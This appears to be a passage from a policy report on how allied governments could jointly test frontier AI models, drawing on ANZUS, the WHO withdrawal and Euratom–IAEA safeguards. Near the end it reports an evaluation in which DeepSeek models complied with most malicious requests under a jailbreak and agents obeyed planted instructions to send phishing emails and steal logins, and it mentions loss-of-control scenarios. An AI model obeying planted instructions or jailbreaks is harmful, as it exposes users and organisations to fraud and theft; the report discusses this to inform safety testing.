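Australia, New Zealand and the United States had been allies under the ANZUS treaty since the early 1950s. In 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The US Navy would not say which of its ships carried them. In early 1985 Prime Minister David Lange's government refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan because it could not be sure the ship had no nuclear weapons aboard.

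The United States pulled out of joint exercises with New Zealand and cut off much of the military intelligence it had been sending. In August 1986 it suspended its treaty obligation to defend the country. Intelligence cooperation did not fully resume until August 2009, according to an American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, and no American warship visited until 2016.

Much of the relationship continued, though. The United States did not impose trade sanctions. The treaty still bound Australia to both the United States and New Zealand, and Australia kept training with New Zealand and sharing its own intelligence. But it had to hold separate exercises with each ally and keep American secrets out of what it sent to Wellington, an early example of the trouble originator control can cause a group.

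The signals intelligence partnership now known as the Five Eyes also survived. The journalist Nicky Hager interviewed intelligence staff for *Secret Power* (1996) and found that New Zealand's agency kept working inside the network during the quarrel. In 1989 the agency opened a station at Waihopai to intercept satellite communications.

Mearsheimer's view explains the losses well. The United States withdrew its own protection and information, and the treaty did not stop it. Keohane's view could explain why the signals network survived, since the agencies had common procedures that would have been hard to rebuild. But the Americans also wanted what New Zealand could intercept in the South Pacific, so self-interest explains the network's survival too. An allied AI institute would be safer if it likewise had something Washington could not easily get elsewhere, such as an unusually good team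 for testing safeguards.

The case also shows how a dispute about one subject can damage cooperation on another. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". There is no evidence that his opinion influenced the decision. But Trump was threatening a 100% tariff on French wine over a digital tax at the time of the Evian summit, so allies cannot assume that AI testing will stay separate from their other disputes.

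### The American withdrawal from the WHO

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization. When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved the country's right to leave with a year's notice, provided it paid its dues for the current financial year. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

The notice period worked only in part. Within a week of the order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, told its staff to stop working with the WHO immediately. The United States, which had been the largest contributor with roughly $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023, also left about $260 million in dues unpaid. But the other members had time to plan. In May 2025 they reduced the proposed budget for the next two years from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and agreed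 to raise their own dues by 20%. The organisation still had to cut nearly a quarter of its staff.

Reporting suffered before the budget did. WHO officials said in early 2025 that American influenza data had stopped arriving, though CDC scientists still joined the February meeting by video to help choose the strains for the next flu vaccine. In July the United States rejected new amendments to the International Health Regulations, the rules on reporting outbreaks. The existing rules require governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Since the withdrawal, it has been unclear how far the United States considers itself bound by them.

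The administration then began to make separate health agreements with individual countries, starting with Kenya in December 2025. These agreements combined American aid with demands such as sharing information on outbreaks, which the administration still wanted but preferred to negotiate with each country. California, by contrast, joined the WHO's outbreak response network in January 2026, as the national withdrawal took effect.

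This case supports Keohane fairly well. The other members kept the WHO, paid more for it and adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States in May 2025, all of which would have been much harder if they had needed to build a new organisation. Mearsheimer can reply that the WHO became smaller and lost a major source of data because one powerful member wanted to leave. Both points are right, because the remaining members could maintain the meetings and rules but could not supply money and data on the same scale as the United States.

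### Which conditions would survive

To test advanced AI and report on it together, allied governments need access to models, expertise, funding, secure channels and a political mandate. The table shows what would probably happen to each of these if the United States cooperates, bargains with allies one at a time, or leaves the shared bodies and asks its companies not to help them.

| Condition | US cooperates | US bargains case by case | US leaves |
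|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early tests of most American models, if developers agree | Some institutes test some models, with uncertain delays | Open-weight and non-American models, and American models on sale unless Washington blocks them |
| Expertise | Allied staff plus American specialists | Allied staff, with American help on some subjects | Allied staff, with less practice on the newest models |
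| Funding | National budgets | National budgets | National budgets, with more work to pay for |
| Secure channels | Existing intelligence links | Links that favour the closest partners | New links for anything the remaining members want to share |
| Political mandate | Strong | Weaker, as members avoid annoying Washington | Depends on a few committed governments |

Access is by far the most fragile of the shared arrangements. A developer's consent is not enough if its government forbids the test. The EU's legal powers would remain in force, but if the Commission demanded a model from an American company and the Commerce Department prohibited its export, the company would have to break one law or leave the European market.

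Expertise would last longer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so the allies would not lose their best testers. The British institute's free software would also keep working. But people who test only last year's models gradually fall behind on new methods of attack, and the best may leave. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, calls any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems too harsh, since the institute could still study open-weight models and anything on public sale.

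An AI mechanism would be less vulnerable than the WHO to a loss of American funding. Each government pays for its own institute, so an American departure would not cause a shortfall in a common budget. A joint secretariat that relied on American money would remove this advantage.

New Zealand's experience suggests that the allies could still exchange their own secrets over secure channels but would have to keep American secrets separate. A group wider than the Five Eyes needs its own channel in any case, and it would be sensible to set one up while relations are good.

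The political mandate is harder to predict. The WHO's members carried on without the United States, but they were nearly 200 governments with a long-established organisation. The G7 has only seven countries, so losing one leaves a much bigger gap. Bitter thinks the others intend to pursue independence and cooperation with Washington at the same time. This gives them reason both to keep a mechanism going and to avoid any finding that would offend the Americans.

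### Limiting the damage

The most obvious protection is a notice period. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Magazine UK, contrasts the June order with ordinary export controls, which generally set out restrictions in advance so that companies can prepare. No government will promise a month's warning before it cuts off a model it considers dangerous, but it might agree that an emergency order would cut off customers at once and leave named allied institutes with access for another 30 days. That would have covered the whole June shutdown and let the British check the jailbreak for themselves.

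The University of Surrey recommends that access guarantees come from governments rather than commercial contracts. A contract between a British ministry and Anthropic would have been little use against the Commerce Department. A promise from Washington would at least make it embarrassing to cut an ally off, but Washington could still break it, as it did with New Zealand despite a full treaty and with the WHO, whose dues it left unpaid.

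Governments can do more to protect the things they own. They can keep copies of test questions, logs and software in several countries, and rotate the job of running the secretariat, so that no single country's departure stops the work. But secret biological tests may be better kept in two countries than in seven, because every extra copy is another chance for a leak.

Allied governments can also place duties on companies instead of states. An allied law could require any developer that sells a frontier model in the country to report serious incidents there and to give the national institute a test version. The duty would still apply if the government in Washington changed or the United States left every shared body. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that a common standard would also give companies more political weight to resist pressure from a single government, since each now negotiates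 alone. An export order could still override the duty to hand over a model, but it would be less likely to stop a company from warning a hospital in Lyon that the model it uses had a dangerous fault.

Allies could also agree beforehand on what counts as an emergency. After the June order, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft rates each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. Anthropic has an interest in that result, so someone else should do the scoring. If the American and British institutes had both scored the technique before 12 June, Lutnick could still have sent the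 letter, but he would have had to explain why he disagreed with them.

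## Whether a mechanism limited to allies is enough

If the American and British institutes scored jailbreaks together, they could settle a dispute about an American model, but that would not help with a model from a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so a French hospital can be running one before any allied institute has examined it.

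Some people think allies should first build a mechanism among themselves and widen it later. Others fear that starting without China would leave out too much or make a wider agreement harder to reach.

### The case for starting small

An institute that finds a way to make a model design a pathogen can tell other governments only if it trusts all of them. Britain heard about the encryption weaknesses through classified channels. The NSA would be very unlikely to send such a message to a body that included China, so British testers in that body would have to leave the most important findings out of their reports.

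*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that Beijing cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and that Washington has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. If this is right, allies who wait for both powers to join will wait a long time. The paper also warns that UN talks, which work by consensus, may end with whatever the least willing government will accept.

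A small group can move faster, although even G7 members have differences to settle. Chan and Alden hope that a joint G7 commitment to human oversight and democratic values could reconcile Europe's concern for ethics with the American drive for innovation.

Outsiders can also join a good standard later. India and Brazil joined the OECD's system for chemical safety studies, and the Financial Stability Board grew out of a G7 forum. But the newcomers got something in return, such as easier exports or a say in the rules, and an allied AI standard would have to offer outsiders some benefit too.

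### What a small group would miss

If Anthropic was right that the freely available Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5, the June order took a tool away from defenders in allied countries and left attackers with a substitute. Allied tests that delay a release will have the same problem whenever a comparable model is free to download.

Developers outside the rules also gain when the rules slow their competitors. A developer that waits four weeks for testers and then repairs what they find may lose customers to a rival that launched in the meantime, and would then have a good argument for asking its government to weaken the tests. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point in September about pauses in AI development, warning that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" will not address the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for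 global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Allies can partly cover developers outside the alliance by regulating every company that sells in their markets. The EU's AI Act already does this, and it does not exempt the most capable open-weight models from its safety duties. A Chinese company that wants European customers therefore faces the same rules as an American one. But the Commission cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, and it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

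A mechanism limited to allies could also deepen the rivalry. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes four competing models of AI governance in July 2026. The UN opened a global dialogue on 6 July. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded American body to vet frontier models, and on 17 July, Xi Jinping presented a Chinese-led organisation aimed at poorer countries. Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain coalition, had been running since December 2025. Countries such as Kenya or Indonesia might have to choose between these models or meet several sets of requirements.

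Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's safety warning seriously but does not want it used as a pretext to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. Dario Amodei's proposal at Evian invites suspicion of such a motive because it combined joint work on safety with limits on chip exports to China. Allies could lower this risk by keeping their testing body out of decisions about export controls.

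### British and UN plans for a wider agreement

Britain will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The guardrails are that people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

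Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister suggests that the independent experts might work inside the companies.

The last guardrail may be the hardest for China to accept. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate on putting models in the hands of good actors. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses them, so the guardrail seems to conflict with the way many Chinese developers, and France's Mistral, release their models.

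In September Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). A day later, Stan reported that Trump had rejected the push for global rules (2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). If Krasodomski is right that Britain needs both the United States and China on board, its first difficulty may be persuading the United States rather than China.

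Chatham House has also published *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), which urges Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers. In another Chatham House piece, *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on Google DeepMind, says Europe will have to follow the American lead and discusses how to talk to China about safety. Britain could try all of this at once, but it chairs the G20 for only a year.

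The G20's record is somewhat encouraging. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, read nine years of G20 documents and found that members had kept cooperating on AI despite their rivalries. But those documents required little of members. A compact that let independent experts check developers would be a much deeper commitment, in Downs and colleagues' sense of "deeper".

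Guterres wants a still wider framework. On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he called on governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

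His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline. The UN has a scientific panel to assess the evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss it, but neither tests models. The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February.

Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-led the UN's dialogue on AI, whose first meeting in Geneva drew representatives of 170 countries. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they argue that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They want the UN to assemble a common baseline from existing texts, including the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and a few countries to run shared regulatory trials and publish what they learn. The leaders of the most inclusive forum thus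 see a use for small groups, provided the results are open to everyone.

### Agreements prepared for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits will break the deadlock between Washington and Beijing. They expect rapid progress only after an AI crisis, such as a financial collapse or a loss of control, makes inaction too damaging. Governments should therefore draft agreements now and keep them ready.

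Their example is a treaty amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. An American-led draft to phase them down existed years before governments were willing to adopt it, so much of the work was done by the time they agreed in Kigali in 2016. An AI draft would likewise have to settle the main duties and how to check compliance. It should also come in separate parts, so that governments could use the ones that fit the crisis.

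Crises do not reliably produce cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the 2008 financial crash, which led to new rules, with Covid-19, which killed millions but led to few lasting arrangements for cooperation. They think cooperation is more likely when a crisis harms all the major powers, the facts are clear, and experts and institutions are already in place. In the pandemic, governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines.

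An AI disaster could easily go the same way. If an American model damaged Chinese banks, Beijing might suspect an attack, and Washington might be unable to prove it was an accident. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend back-channels like the hotline between Moscow and Washington. This suggests that membership should depend on the task. Allies can keep secret test results among themselves, but an agent spreading across the world's servers would also affect China, so a warning should reach Beijing within hours.

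The allied institutes could write much of the draft, since they know what a useful incident report contains. They should show it to Chinese experts before a crisis, because a text that Chinese officials first see during an emergency will look to them like an American demand.

### China's own proposals

China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for testing based on levels of risk, supported talks on an international institution under the UN, and opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely home. The body Xi presented a year later is aimed at the Global South, whose governments may value an offer of technology more than an offer of tests.

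These proposals contain a good deal about development and equal access, but much less about who would inspect a Chinese developer. The Chinese government does have power over its companies. It requires a security assessment of many public chatbots before they launch, though much of the assessment concerns forbidden political content.

There is also some common ground with China on dangerous capabilities. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia AI requires tests for extreme risks before release, and that Chinese national standards lean towards the same approach. Some of these tests will be secret, but scientists could standardise others for everyone to use.

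The easiest wider agreement might therefore let each side test its own models with shared methods, but each would then have to trust the other's results. Nuclear inspectors had to solve the same problem in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency

In March 1957 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty that created Euratom, a community for developing nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had members on both sides of the Cold War, began work the same year. Both were to run safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to other uses, especially weapons.

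Euratom's inspectors could enter civil nuclear sites, read the records and question staff. Euratom could also take nuclear material away from a company that broke the rules, or put the company under outside administration. Material for military use was exempt, which suited France. Few allied governments have comparable powers over AI developers today.

In 1958 the United States agreed to supply Euratom countries with nuclear fuel under Euratom's own safeguards instead of the IAEA's. The Soviet Union objected that this was self-inspection. It most feared a West German bomb, and it did not trust West Germany's allies to report one.

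The dispute became urgent in 1967, during negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty would require countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Euratom's members wanted to keep their own inspectors and avoid a second set of inspections, but the Soviet Union would not trust Euratom to inspect its own members. Japan did not want stricter inspections than its West German competitors faced.

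The final text required an agreement with the IAEA but let countries make one as a group. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed theirs in April 1973, and it took effect in February 1977. Under this agreement, companies sent their accounts to Euratom, which checked them and passed them to the IAEA. Euratom did the regular inspections. IAEA inspectors observed some of them and worked in joint teams with Euratom's inspectors at certain sensitive plants.

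The IAEA could also take its own measurements, and it reached its own conclusions. This was probably the main reason it could accept the arrangement, because it could use Euratom's work without having to trust Euratom's findings. It also helped that Euratom was experienced and answered to no single government, so an Italian might inspect a German plant. Euratom's members also had a strong bargaining position. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries did not ratify the treaty until 1975, after they had settled the terms of inspection, and without West Germany, IAEA inspections would have missed the country Moscow worried about most. Japan obtained similar recognition for its national system.

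The two bodies still repeated much of each other's work. In 1992 they agreed to share equipment and laboratories and, where possible, to let one inspector do a job for both.

Euratom shows that allies can start alone and later join a global system, even over the objections of a hostile power. But it took almost 20 years, and the argument over self-inspection slowed the wider treaty. The will for that treaty came from Washington and Moscow, not Euratom. Both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and they already had an international agency to do the checking. No such agency exists for AI, and the two leading powers have not agreed on what they want to prevent.

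Rivals can also form a small group. Argentina and Brazil were rivals with secret nuclear programmes until 1991, when they set up a joint inspectorate and signed an agreement that brought in the IAEA. They had decided that each would be safer if it could see what the other was doing. The United States and China might one day reach the same conclusion about some AI risks, whatever the allies do.

Allies who want to follow Euratom's path should prepare from the beginning for suspicious outsiders. Keeping complete logs and fixed copies of the models they test would let a later partner repeat a sample of the work. Outsiders who are given only the conclusions will have the same reason to reject them that Moscow had.

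### Why nuclear material is easier to track

Nuclear inspectors can use simple bookkeeping. They add what a plant received to its opening stock, then subtract what it shipped and what it has left. If a plant started with 400 kg of plutonium, received 100 kg, shipped 90 kg and now has 408 kg, then 400 + 100 − 90 − 408 = 2 kg is missing. That gap is worrying but below 8 kg, the amount of plutonium at which the IAEA cannot rule out a bomb.

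The method has limits even for plutonium. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, ten times the threshold. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, but nothing comparable would work for AI models.

| | Nuclear material | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Leaves less behind | Leaves the original untouched |
| Transport | Heavy containers, and radiation that detectors can pick up | A file sent over the internet |
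| Dangerous amount | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No agreed measure |
| Production | Large, specialised plants | Large data centres to train a model, far smaller computers to modify it |
| Change over time | Slow and predictable | New tools or training can quickly make a model more dangerous |

AI chips are a closer match, because governments can count them and they are hard to make. But counting them shows only how much computing a country could do, not whether a model trained on them can hack a bank. An AI inspector would have to test the model, and could never be sure that the developer had no better one elsewhere.

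The IAEA had a similar gap in its inspections. Before 1991 it regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in other buildings, sometimes on the same site. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so bringing China into an AI agreement would not by itself reveal what Chinese developers were doing. The IAEA later gained wider rights to visit undeclared places, but China already objects to much less than that.

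### Testing Chinese models without permission

Allies don't need China's agreement to test Chinese models whose weights are public. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It downloaded the weights, ran the models on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. On average, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. In simulations, hijacked agents sent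 phishing emails and stole users' login details.

The finding about hijacked agents is the most useful for an ordinary buyer. A hospital that lets such an agent read its email is at risk even if nobody on its staff means any harm. A determined criminal can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, including American ones, so for governments worried about such criminals, the jailbreak result matters less than what the model can do without its safeguards.

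The evaluation also came after V3.1 had been public for almost six weeks and R1 for more than eight months. The testers could warn users, but they could not delay either release or read DeepSeek's internal records. Weights alone don't reveal all the data a model learned from. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, so allies can test them only as customers.

Politics may have reduced the evaluation's influence abroad. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", and the testers compared costs and counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. Both are legitimate subjects, but a reader in Brazil could take the publication for an advertisement. The same results would be more convincing if they came from several countries that had tested American, European and Chinese models in the same way. The models named in the Network's joint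 exercises came from Meta, Mistral and Google, so the allies have yet to publish a joint test of a named Chinese model.

### What would show that an allied start helps

The useful evidence that the allies had caused a split into two rival camps would be a change in behaviour that follows from something the allies did. The existence of two camps would not prove it, because China proposed its own organisation before the G7 had agreed on any mechanism.

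As an experiment in 2027, the Network could test three open-weight models, one each from the United States, Europe and China, and publish its methods, its logs and all the questions that are safe to share. It would then invite Chinese institutes to repeat the work. Singapore would be a good host, since it belongs to the Network and has already brought American and Chinese scientists together to discuss safety research.

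If Chinese testers took part and either got similar results or found a mistake that the allies then corrected, starting with allies would have produced a method both sides could use. It would be an even better sign if a Chinese developer let an outside institute test a model before release. If India or Brazil used the method, that would show it appeals to countries outside the rivalry.

Other events would support the critics. China might join tests run by the UN but refuse identical ones run by the Network. Chinese developers might stop publishing technical details because allied governments had used them to justify export controls. Allied developers might persuade their own governments to weaken tests by pointing to Chinese competitors. The allies might also block a workable UN text to protect their own mechanism.

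The Manchester summit will be another test of whether starting with allies makes a wider agreement easier. If China accepts a definition of an AI incident that the allied institutes drafted, their early work will have helped. If China refuses but has accepted much the same text at the UN, that would be evidence against starting with allies. A Chinese refusal would show very little if the United States had also refused to sign.
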